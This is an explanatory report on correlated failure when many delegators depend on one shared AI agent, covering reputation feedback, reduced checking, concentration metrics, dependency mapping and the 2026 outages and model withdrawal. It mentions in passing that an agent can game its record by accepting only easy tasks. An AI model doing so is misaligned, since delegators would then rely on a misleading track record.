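# Correlated failure when many delegators depend on one trusted AI agent

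## What happens when many delegators share one agent

When many people, companies and computer programs hand tasks to the same AI agent, one fault in that agent can disrupt all their work at once. Engineers call it correlated failure when failures happen together more often than they would if they were independent. Reactor safety studies have dealt with this problem since the 1970s, because a second emergency generator adds little protection if one bad maintenance procedure can disable both.

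An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act through a tool and observe the result. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. A delegator is any person, organisation or other agent that hands a task to an agent.

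### Delegation, reputation and trust

A building firm might use its own agent to handle purchasing. When a steel supplier sends a contract, the firm's agent, which has no particular skill in contract law, compares the records of specialist agents and sends the document to an outside agent that only reviews contracts. The outside agent returns a marked-up copy with the risky clauses listed, and the firm's agent carries on with the purchase. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as splitting up work. In this example, the contract agent gets access to the document, and its operator has to answer for the review.

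Agents that hire other agents were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design. They did find suppliers offering agents as a service, so a company can buy a working agent without building one. Many customers can therefore already depend on one supplier's agent, even where a human employee does the delegating.

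The building firm's agent chose by track record, which Tomašev and colleagues distinguish from trust. They define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is the degree to which a particular delegator believes the agent can do a task within the stated limits and as intended. They also describe trust as a private threshold that varies with the context. The building firm may decline to give the contract agent the contract for a hospital, even if the agent has an excellent record on routine supply contracts.

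Every delegator can see the same reputation, but each decides for itself how much to trust the agent. An agent can also manipulate its record by accepting only easy tasks, so that it shows few failures. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues propose, agents with a poor reputation work under spending caps and compulsory oversight, while those with a good reputation work with minimal intervention. Delegators in the scheme also check an agent's work less when they trust it more, so the agent with the most customers may be the one whose work they check least.

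The same paper gives a general warning that "insufficient diversity in delegation targets increases the correlation of failures" and may lead to cascading disruption. It adds that a network designed for extreme efficiency without adequate redundancy risks becoming brittle. It uses the phrase "cognitive monoculture" for over-dependence on a few underlying models and agents, or on a few recipes for safety training. More broadly, a monoculture is a state in which most decisions or tasks in a field depend on the same model or agent.

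*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a framework, including sketches of backup clauses and ways to revoke an agent's permissions, but it reports no experiment, such as removing the most popular agent from a market and counting what fails. Other documents make much the same argument. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which Tomašev and colleagues cite, argues that agents running on a few similar models will share failure modes, security holes and biases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, faults in a widely used model can reach every application that depends on it. The reasoning is sound, but it does not establish how strong the correlation is in practice.

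### Failing together and failing for the same reason

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops everything that depends on it. If the building firm has no other way to get a contract read, the contract agent is a single point of failure for the firm's purchasing. If a thousand firms depend on the same agent in this way, its failure stops purchasing at all of them.

A common cause is a single fault or event that makes several components fail. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), common-cause failure involves a cause to which the components are susceptible and a coupling factor, the condition that exposes all of them to it. A shared design, maintenance crew or environment can be a coupling factor. In the NRC's example, poor control of procedures leads a technician to set a switch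 wrongly on motor-operated valve A, which then fails. An inspector finds the same switch set correctly on valve B, but valve B may still be affected, because the same poor procedures could have left it with badly installed packing. The two valves can share a cause even if they fail through different mechanisms and at different moments, as long as their failures tend to occur close together.

Delegators who share an agent are completely coupled, because they all depend on the same component rather than on similar ones. Common causes can also affect delegators who share no technology. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, gives the example of a single appeal ruling that widens liability for companies deploying AI and so raises the expected losses of many otherwise independent policyholders on the same day.

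Simultaneous failures do not prove a common cause. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026. Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that outages at each are common, but that all three at once is unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI attributed its first errors to a routing fault and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" it had affected. That apology makes a link between the outages conceivable, but public information did not confirm one, and three separate faults can overlap by chance.

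In a cascade, one failure causes further failures elsewhere. Fraunhofer's *Cascading Failure*, a collection of definitions from work on critical infrastructure, includes a definition for failures that cross between systems, in which a disruption in one system makes a component fail in a second, and the second system is then disrupted too. Suppose the contract agent stops and the building firm cannot sign for its steel. The steel supplier's lorries stand idle, though the supplier never used the agent. The outage is a common cause of failure for the firms that delegated to the agent, while the disruption to the supplier is part of a cascade.

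### Three ways a shared agent can fail its delegators

**When the agent stops answering**, delegators notice quickly because the work doesn't come back. On 3 September, OpenAI put a fix in place about half an hour after its routing error began, while some of Grok's services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. The direct harm is delay, which affects all the delegators at the same time.

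**It answers wrongly and nobody notices.** Suppose an update leaves the contract agent misreading clauses that cap a supplier's liability. Reviews keep arriving on time and in the usual format. Ten human lawyers would probably make different mistakes, but Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in one specification can repeat identically across every running copy of an agent. Another agent may then accept the faulty review as valid input and act on it. Delegators may discover the error long after they have marked the task complete, in which case Tomašev and colleagues would lower the agent's reputation retroactively. Until someone finds the error, though, each bad review counts as a success and makes the agent look more dependable, and delegators with a spare agent don't know they have a reason to switch.

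**Someone else withdraws or alters the agent.** The agent may be working perfectly when its operator retires the underlying model or a government forbids its use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists the retirement or abrupt withdrawal of a widely used model among the events that can change the risks of many businesses at once. Alteration is harder to spot than withdrawal because the agent's name and address stay the same. Delegators who chose the agent for its record are then relying on a version with a shorter history than they think, since the old version earned that record. Better engineering of the agent would not prevent withdrawal or alteration, because others make those decisions.

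### The same average and a different worst day

To see how sharing an agent affects risk, suppose that 1,000 delegators each need one contract reviewed every day, and that any agent they might use has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. Suppose first that each delegator uses a separate agent and that the agents fail independently. The average number of failures is then 1,000 × 0.01, or 10 a day. The variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 9.9, so the standard deviation is about 3. Most days therefore have between 7 and 13 failures.

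If all 1,000 delegators instead share one agent with the same 1% daily chance of failure, nothing fails on 99 days in 100 and all 1,000 delegations fail on the other day. The average is still 10 failures a day (1,000 failures over 100 days).

| | 1,000 separate, independent agents | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the daily count | about 3 | about 99 |
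| Days with no failure at all | about one in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Days on which all 1,000 fail | practically never | one in 100 |
| Failures per delegator in a year | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

The last row shows why the danger is easy to miss. Each delegator has three or four bad days a year under either arrangement, and its own log looks the same in both. The agent's reputation doesn't show the difference either, since its record can be 99% whether it serves one customer or a thousand. The difference shows only when someone adds up all the delegators' failures for each day.

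If harms simply add up, 1,000 failures on one day do as much damage as 10 failures on each of 100 days, and sharing an agent has the advantage that a single repair restores everybody. The objection to sharing holds only if harm grows faster than the number of failures, as it does whenever people compete for the same help. Suppose human lawyers can do 50 emergency reviews a day for the delegators. With separate agents, the lawyers can cover essentially every failure. With one shared agent, no reviews are needed on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day 1,000 contracts need review and the lawyers leave 950 unread. The average number of uncovered failures rises from almost zero to 9.5 a day, although no agent has become less reliable.

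The shared agent may also be more reliable than the alternatives. If its chance of failure is 0.5%, each delegator halves its failures by choosing it, and the average across the group falls to 5 a day. But all 1,000 still fail together, on one day in 200. Each delegator made a sensible choice, but together those choices created a risk to the whole group that none of them intended. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on financial regulation in Britain, similarly describes concentration as individually reasonable decisions that add up to a collective vulnerability, and notes that no single firm can fully observe the correlation across its sector.

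Real markets lie between the two columns of the table, because agents with different names may run on the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. If every pair of agents has a correlation ρ between their daily failures, the variance of the daily number of failures among a thousand delegators becomes 9.9 × (1 + 999ρ). A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 10. At that correlation, when one agent fails, the chance that any given other agent fails on the same day rises from 1% to about 2%. Telling this effect from chance using the daily records of only two agents would take roughly a century of data.

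This calculation leaves out cascades, so the 1,000 failures on the bad day are a minimum. It also counts every failure as obvious, though wrong answers can go undetected.

Anyone responsible for reducing the risk can start by measuring how many delegators rely on the same agent, then trace the models, data centres and permissions that the agent needs. Estimates of how an outage or a wrong answer spreads depend on both. The next steps are to choose backups and test a way of switching to them. Market-wide limits come last because they require an authority that individual delegators do not have.

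## Measure how far delegators rely on the same agent

When a delegator chooses an agent for its record, it also adds to that record. Suppose the building firm sends its steel contract to the agent with the most successful reviews. If the review goes well, the agent has one more success to show the next firm. A new agent may be just as good, but it has no record, so it gets no work with which to build one. Economists call this the cold-start trap.

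### How a record attracts more work

The Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, shows how far this feedback can go even when the agents are equally good. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Red balls stand for contract agent A's past successes and blue balls for agent B's, so each new delegator picks an agent with probability proportional to that agent's number of past successes.

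The first task is equally likely to go to either agent. If A gets it, A has two of the three balls and gets the second task with probability 2/3. The chance that A gets both tasks is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. B has the same chance of getting both, which leaves 1/3 for one task each. After n tasks, A is equally likely to have received any number of them from 0 to n, each with probability 1/(n + 1). In the long run A's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, so there is a 20% chance that one of these two identical agents ends up with more than 90% of the work.

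Delegators who look only at the top of a ranking respond more than proportionally to an agent's record. If the probability of choosing an agent is proportional to the square of its record, an agent with 10 successes has an 80% chance (100/125) of getting the next task over a rival with 5, instead of 67% under proportional choice. Under this rule, one agent eventually gets every further task, and the agent that gets the first task has about a 54% chance of getting all the others too. Any power above 1 eventually leads to the same monopoly, while a power below 1 brings the two agents back towards equal shares. A marketplace operator can estimate the power from its own logs by comparing how often delegators pick each agent with how long its record is, though it must allow for real differences in quality.

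Those differences make a real market hard to interpret, since a leading agent may owe its position to merit, early luck or both. Separating the two requires running the same market several times from the same start. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. A fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads.

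They ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. Songs appeared in random order in the first experiment, and with each world's most downloaded song at the top in the second. In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, reported this inequality as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song has everything. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds with random order and from 0.45 to 0.56 across the ranked worlds. It was 0.19 for the independent group in the second experiment. Ranking the songs also raised a participant's chance of listening to the most popular one from about 20% to almost 50%.

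Salganik and colleagues found that the songs independent listeners liked best still rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, the researchers showed participants the songs' popularity in inverted order. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole. A forged track record might win an agent real work in the same way.

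### Whether AI agents crowd onto the same options

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market, where capacity is limited and a bad choice matters more than it does when downloading a free song. Fifty AI agents, each acting for a company with goods to move, chose among 20 haulage carriers every day for 30 days. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and saw each carrier's price, capacity, speciality and customer rating. On the first day, the favourite carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. Changing the model while keeping the same set of carriers did not change the favourite.

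The urn model cannot explain the crowding on the first day, because no agent could see what the others had chosen. The agents crowded because they weighed the same information in much the same way. Showing agents live ratings did not detectably change the final concentration compared with showing them frozen ratings or the carriers' true reliability. Dividing the 50 agents among the three companies' models had no clear effect.

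Over the month, the three most popular carriers' share of first choices fell from 79% to 42%. Random choice would have given them 18%. Full carriers turned loads away and raised their prices, so newcomers got work. One carrier with a true reliability of 0.90 began with a displayed rating of 0.25, based on four reviews. It carried 81 loads and finished the month with a rating of 0.84. When Ezaki and colleagues slowed the price changes, the favourite still lost its position, but later, which suggests that the capacity limit caused most of the shift.

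This is good evidence that the cold-start trap is avoidable, but the result depends on lorries filling up. The operator of a software agent can often run more copies instead of turning work away, so newcomers may never get any overflow. In the simulation, a carrier's reliability also had no effect on whether a load arrived, so the agents could not learn from bad deliveries.

Low prices can lead many buyers to the same seller, even without the help of reputation. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied a market for expert services, such as repairs, in which buyers cannot tell whether they needed the work they paid for. Four buyers and four sellers, all running on GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Sellers who attracted any business had 3.03 buyers each on average, compared with 1.54 in earlier experiments with people. When buyers could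 recognise sellers from previous rounds, the average was almost the same, at 3.10. The buyers mostly followed low prices and kept returning to sellers who intended to give inadequate treatment to almost every buyer with a serious problem, so a seller's popularity in that market was not evidence of good work.

Response speed also affects who gets the work. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents negotiated with businesses' agents. The customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time, and most models contacted only a few of the available businesses. Because the market kept no history, businesses could win work by replying quickly but not by building a good record.

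AI agents respond to ratings they can see. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and found that ratings, prices and nudges swayed the models far more than they swayed people. OpenAI's o4 Mini was 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it had the higher rating. The response varies by model, though. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) gave one product a rating just 0.1 higher than otherwise identical ones. GPT-4o missed it in about 72% of trials, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never did.

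The same researchers found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a substantial share of purchases from some products to others. If many delegators use one model to choose their agents, an update to that model could switch them all to a different agent at once. Any measurement of reliance therefore needs repeating after a major update to the model, even if the available agents haven't changed.

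### How trust reduces checking

Reliance on one agent would be less dangerous if delegators checked its work. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how a good record affects checking by charging for each check. Four agents play a series of escape games. Each holds one puzzle, and the team escapes only if someone submits the correct four-part password. An agent can pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it, but whenever a round passes without a submission, the game eliminates an agent at random.

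Three of the four agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script, which let Chen decide when it would be right or wrong. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. If the model checked less than that version did, the difference reflects the scripted agent's record rather than the model's general caution.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, reliable partner | Reduction |
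|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 8% |

The four more capable models largely stopped checking. The drop in checks for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the drop for GPT-5.4-mini could be too. These counts cover checks on the whole team, not just the scripted partner.

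Chen then made the partner fail twice, either in the first two games or in games one and five. After two failures in a row, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at that partner, against 24% when the failures were further apart. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. Without memory, both models aimed about 24% of their checks at the partner. The total number of checks was almost the same under both schedules, so the timing of the failures mainly changed whom these models checked. Chen ran each schedule only ten times per model, with simple arithmetic puzzles, so the percentages may not carry over to contract review.

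The timing matters for a shared agent because an outage gives all its delegators a cluster of failures at the same moment, and they may then all become suspicious of it together. But more checking is not always safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and survived the least, and 99% of its deaths were random eliminations after rounds in which nobody submitted a password.

When delegators check less, an agent's record also looks better than it should. Suppose the contract agent gets 2% of its reviews wrong, and delegators notice an error only when they check. If they check half the reviews at random, they record a failure rate of 1%. If they come to trust the agent and check only a tenth, the recorded rate falls to 0.2%, although the agent is no better. The improved record then attracts more delegators. Anyone measuring reliance on an agent should therefore also measure what proportion of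 its work delegators check.

### Measure market share, then what would stop

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. If four agents handle 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the tasks, the index is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.52. The index equals the probability that two tasks picked at random went to the same agent. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized agents that would produce the same concentration, here about 1.9.

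Public usage figures cover model providers rather than agents, and they differ on which provider leads. *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*, a 2025 chart by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, puts Anthropic at 32% of business use, OpenAI at 25% (down from 50% at the end of 2023) and Google at 20%. Aigazine, an online magazine, reports later Menlo figures for 2025 that put Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27%, Google at 21% and Meta at 8%. The venture capital firm a16z, using data to December 2025, found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models.

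The Aigazine shares give an index of about 0.28, equivalent to 3.5 equal providers. In the a16z data, OpenAI's 56% share alone would contribute 0.31, which implies at most 3.2 equal providers. The two sources rank providers differently, but by either estimate the market is about as concentrated as one with two to four equal providers. Many companies use more than one provider. In a panel of about 1,000 companies that a16z cites, around 85% had adopted OpenAI's products and 55% Anthropic's, so at least 40% had both. Those companies still may not be able to move a particular task from one to the other.

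To find out, delegators have to look at individual tasks. A task is critical if serious harm follows when nobody finishes it in time. The more useful measure is the share of all critical tasks that would stop if one agent became unavailable. Suppose the four agents in the example handle a total of 1,000 tasks a day, 100 of them critical.

| Agent | Share of all tasks | Critical tasks | Critical tasks with no substitute in time | Share of critical tasks that would stop |
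|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20 | 5 | 5% |
| B | 10% | 60 | 45 | 45% |
| C | 10% | 10 | 2 | 2% |
| D | 10% | 10 | 3 | 3% |

Agent A dominates the market, but most of its work can wait or be done by someone else. Losing B would do nine times as much damage to critical work as losing A. Splitting A's tasks among seven equal agents would lower the Herfindahl index from 0.52 to 0.10 but would not reduce the danger from B. Arranging backups for B's 45 exposed tasks would remove that danger without changing the index. The second measure matters more because it counts the work that would stop, whereas the index weights every task the same regardless of deadlines or backups.

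Reliance on an agent for critical tasks is harder to measure than the agent's market share. A marketplace operator can calculate market shares from its billing records, but only the delegators know which of their tasks are critical. For each one, a delegator has to find out how long the task can wait, who else could do it within that time and whether that substitute has recently done similar work. A regulator or marketplace operator would then have to collect the answers and add them up for each agent.

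The total will probably be too low. Some delegators rely on B without knowing it, because an agent they hired passes work on to B. Others may all name the same substitute, which could not take on everybody's work at once.

### What a clean record cannot prove

Delegators often accept this kind of dependence because the agent has never failed. How strong that evidence is depends on the number of independent trials behind it. If an agent fails each trial with probability p, its chance of passing all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. For large n, this bound is close to 3/n (the rule of three), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

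Suppose the contract agent has completed 10,000 reviews in 30 days and every one was correct. This is strong evidence that it rarely makes errors that strike each review separately, such as misreading an unusual clause, because the upper bound on their rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. But a common cause, such as a faulty update or an outage, would affect all of a day's reviews together. The agent has had only 30 daily trials for such failures, so its record is compatible with a rate of up to about 10% a day, or one failure affecting every delegator roughly every ten days.

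Having more delegators doesn't make it quicker to show that common failures are rare. A thousand delegators who all use the agent during the same 30 days still provide only 30 days of evidence. It takes about 300 days without a common failure to show that the daily chance of one is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes more than eight years, and few agents will run unchanged for that long.

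Days are also the wrong unit for some causes. If the danger comes from updates, each update is a trial, and an agent that has had three updates without failing could still have a 63% chance of failing at the next one. When the failure is a wrong answer that nobody would notice without checking, only checked work counts. If delegators checked only 1,000 of the 10,000 reviews, the bound for separate errors would rise from 0.03% to 0.3%.

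A clean record is even weaker evidence of reliability when a delegator chose the agent because of it. Suppose 20 agents each have a 5% chance of failing on any day. Each has about a 21% chance of going 30 days without failing, so about four of the 20 will have perfect records by luck. Those four are no more reliable than the other 16. Marketplaces could make records more informative by publishing the number of days and updates each one covers and the proportion of tasks that somebody checked, as well as the number of tasks completed.

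## Trace what the agent itself depends on

A clean record also doesn't show what could make an agent fail. The building firm's contract agent depends on a language model, a company that runs it and a data centre that houses it, none of which the firm chose. If a second contract agent depends on any of the same things, one fault can stop both, even though they have different names and separate records.

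### List the layers from the agent down

A dependency layer is something an agent needs to work. The table lists questions to ask about each layer and the evidence that would answer them. An API is the interface that programs, including agents, use to send requests to a model.

| Layer | Questions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and tools (the software around the model, and the services it calls) | Which outside services does the agent use during a task? Does it hire other agents? | The operator's list of tools; logs of the agent's calls |
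| Model | Which model and version does the work? Who can change it, and with how much notice? | Contract terms; version names in the logs; the same test tasks, repeated every week |
| Provider (the company that runs the model and sells access) | From whom does the operator buy access? | Invoices; the operator's list of subcontractors |
| Cloud or data centre | Which sites run the model? Can the provider carry on without any one of them? | The provider's written answer; the result of a test in which it switched a site off |
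| Network | Which companies carry requests to the model? Do the website and the API use the same route? | The provider's reports on past incidents; test requests by each route |
| Legal permission | Which governments could stop the provider from offering the model, or the firm from using it? | Licences and terms of service; the location and nationality of the companies and users |

The firm should start with one critical task and trace its dependencies layer by layer. At each layer, it records the supplier, the version or location, and how it knows, then asks that supplier about the next layer. It can stop once a failure further down would no longer delay the task past its deadline. If a supplier refuses to answer, the firm should write "unknown", because a blank cell would look as if there were no dependency. Such refusals are one argument for disclosure rules.

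The effect of an outage also depends on when the agent needs the layer that failed. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared outages at AI companies with activity on the Ethereum blockchain, which records the release of new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of addresses releasing new programs fell to about two thirds of its normal level. Programs already in use kept trading, probably because they don't use a language model while they run. An agent that needs a model for every task would have stopped immediately.

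An agent may not always run on the model named in its contract. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of failures in applications that use several model providers, includes unannounced changes that providers make when they are short of capacity. A provider may run the model at lower numerical precision or send requests to a smaller version. Repeating the same test tasks can reveal such a change. The classification also covers faults in the scaffold that prolong a provider's problem, such as a request-limit counter that never resets after an error. Two agents built on the same scaffold could both stay stuck after their separate providers recover.

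Two users of the same model may reach it through different networks. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration at an outside networking company kept some people off OpenAI's websites for about three hours, according to OpenAI (2025). OpenAI's phone apps and API kept working, so an employee using the ChatGPT website could have lost access while an agent using the API kept running. A network failure can also affect both routes. On 23 July 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted traffic to one region and caused errors in both ChatGPT and the API. Service had begun to recover when the same provider's automatic defences against attacks caused a second wave of errors. The incident lasted six hours and 42 minutes.

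Customers cannot discover some of an agent's dependencies. Four days before that incident, cloud maintenance cut off one region's copy of a database behind an internal identity service, and some ChatGPT users could not load their conversations. OpenAI redirected traffic away from the region and restored service in just under an hour. Delegators can't list a database they don't know about, but they can ask whether the provider can move work out of a failed region and how long the move takes.

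### A map for one firm with two agents

Suppose the building firm keeps a spare contract agent. The spare comes from a different operator and runs on a different company's model, so the firm assumes the two agents will not fail together. In this invented map, letters stand for the suppliers.

| Layer | Usual agent | Spare agent | Shared? | How the firm knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and tools | Own software; legal database L | Own software; legal database L | Database L | Both operators' tool lists |
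| Model | M, version fixed by contract | N, which the operator may replace without notice | Not at present | Contracts and logs |
| Provider | P | Q | No | Subcontractor lists |
| Cloud or data centre | Cloud C, eastern region, and a rented site | Cloud C, region undisclosed | Cloud C, and perhaps the region | Written answers from P and Q |
| Network | Company W | Unknown | Unknown | Incident reports from P; Q declined to answer |
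| Legal permission | US export law | US export law | Yes | P and Q are both American |

The agents use different models and providers, the two layers a buyer is most likely to check. But they share a database, a cloud company and a government that could restrict both models, and the firm should treat the network as shared until Q answers. The spare agent's operator could also switch from model N to model M without telling anyone, so the firm needs to recheck that row from time to time.

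A shared layer makes a joint failure possible, but the map does not show how likely one is. In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) collected failure data on cloud, web and gaming services and found that services for end users fail less often than the infrastructure beneath them. They think this is because the services' builders plan for faults in that infrastructure. If P and Q can both run without the eastern region, its loss may cause only a short interruption. Database L could be the greater danger if neither agent can review a contract without it, but that dependence may also be the easiest problem to fix, for instance by keeping a local copy.

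### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

The data-centre row is hard to fill in even after a failure, as the outages of Claude, Grok and ChatGPT on 3 September 2026 showed. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California.

| | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13:23 | 13:30 | 14:43 |
| End | 16:16 | 17:07 | 15:17 |
| Duration | 2 h 53 min | 3 h 37 min | 34 min |
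| Company's stated cause | An "infrastructure issue" | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis | A routing error |

By the reported times, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for 34 minutes. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start times for Claude and Grok, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* gives the length of Grok's outage. OpenAI gave WIRED the times for ChatGPT. Xinhua reported that OpenAI's status page later recorded another period of errors for ChatGPT.

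The Claude outage affected fewer models as it went on. According to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, Anthropic announced at 13:41 that it had identified the cause. Nine minutes later it listed the affected models as Mythos and Fable (versions 5 and 5.1), Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. By 15:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems.

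People first suspected a supplier that all three companies used. Microsoft's Azure cloud was a plausible candidate because OpenAI has long run on it and Anthropic also uses Microsoft's infrastructure. But WIRED found that Azure, Amazon Web Services and the network company Cloudflare had reported no outages that day, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic blamed an outside supplier. CircleID reported that Azure's public dashboard showed no broad problem. This is good evidence against a large Azure failure, though a smaller fault might not have appeared there.

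Memphis is a more specific possibility, because Anthropic rents computers there from SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. According to *Colossus 1*, Epoch AI's profile of the data centre, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of its computing capacity, which Anthropic put at more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic began using it around the start of June.

SpaceXAI's apology to its "compute partners" fits a shared failure in Memphis, and so does the timing of the errors at Claude and Grok, which began seven minutes apart. An AI-generated summary on IsDown also mentions "overloaded" errors at Claude, which could result from a sudden loss of computers or a surge in demand.

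But SpaceXAI did not name the partners or the building. If Anthropic had all of Colossus 1, Grok was presumably running somewhere else, so a fault confined to that building would not explain both outages. Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft, as ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* notes. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED. The companies' statements do not connect OpenAI's routing error with Memphis, though some people speculated that users leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT.

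No one has established a common cause for any two of the three outages. But the lease makes SpaceXAI a data-centre supplier to both Claude and Grok, so a firm with one agent on each should mark that layer as shared on its map, even if the September failures were unrelated.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three months earlier, Anthropic's customers had lost access to two models that were working normally. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It disabled both models for every customer that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as used by hundreds of millions of people. The company understood that officials were worried about a way of bypassing the model's safeguards, but disputed that this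 justified a withdrawal.

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. A provider can block whole countries by internet address, but an address does not reveal citizenship. A single American company's account may also serve employees of many nationalities, or agents that pass their results to them. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that Anthropic announced it could not block only foreign persons at short notice. It could comply that evening only by switching the models off for everyone.

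Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that all of Anthropic's models other than Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed up, including Opus 4.8, then the latest Opus model. Kahn also says Fable 5 is built on Mythos. A firm with one agent on Fable 5 and another on Mythos 5 therefore listed two models but depended on a single underlying one, and it lost both agents at once.

On 26 June the government let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said these were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers could move work to Opus 4.8 or another company's model, but there is little public evidence of how they coped. The documented response is a lawsuit, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. Mayer Brown reports that the plaintiff, an Anthropic customer with employees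 in Canada, asked a court to overturn the order.

A careful delegator would probably have marked the legal layer as safe on 11 June. The Commerce Department had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote access to software as an export, and companies relied on them. The department also issued the order as a private letter to one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that officials send such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chip technology, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. A delegator can't look up a private letter in advance, so the useful entry in the map is the government that could send one.

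In June, Opus 4.8 kept running while the government's order kept Fable 5 offline. In September both models failed, and Opus 4.8 was among the last to recover. The two models shared some infrastructure, so a firm that had considered only the June outage would have overestimated their independence.

### How often model services fail, and how often together

Wu's registry covers 30 AI providers. For the 17 that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models that most agents run on, Wu merged 5,291 status reports into 3,085 separate incidents between 1 January 2025 and 12 October 2026. Of those, 709 disrupted services that developers use and lasted one to 24 hours. The table gives Wu's counts for three companies and averages calculated from them.

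| Provider | Disruptions of 1 to 24 hours | Total hours | Average length | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 2.8 hours | one every 2.1 days |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.1 hours | one every 3.7 days |
| Google | 37 | 218 | 5.9 hours | one every 17.6 days |

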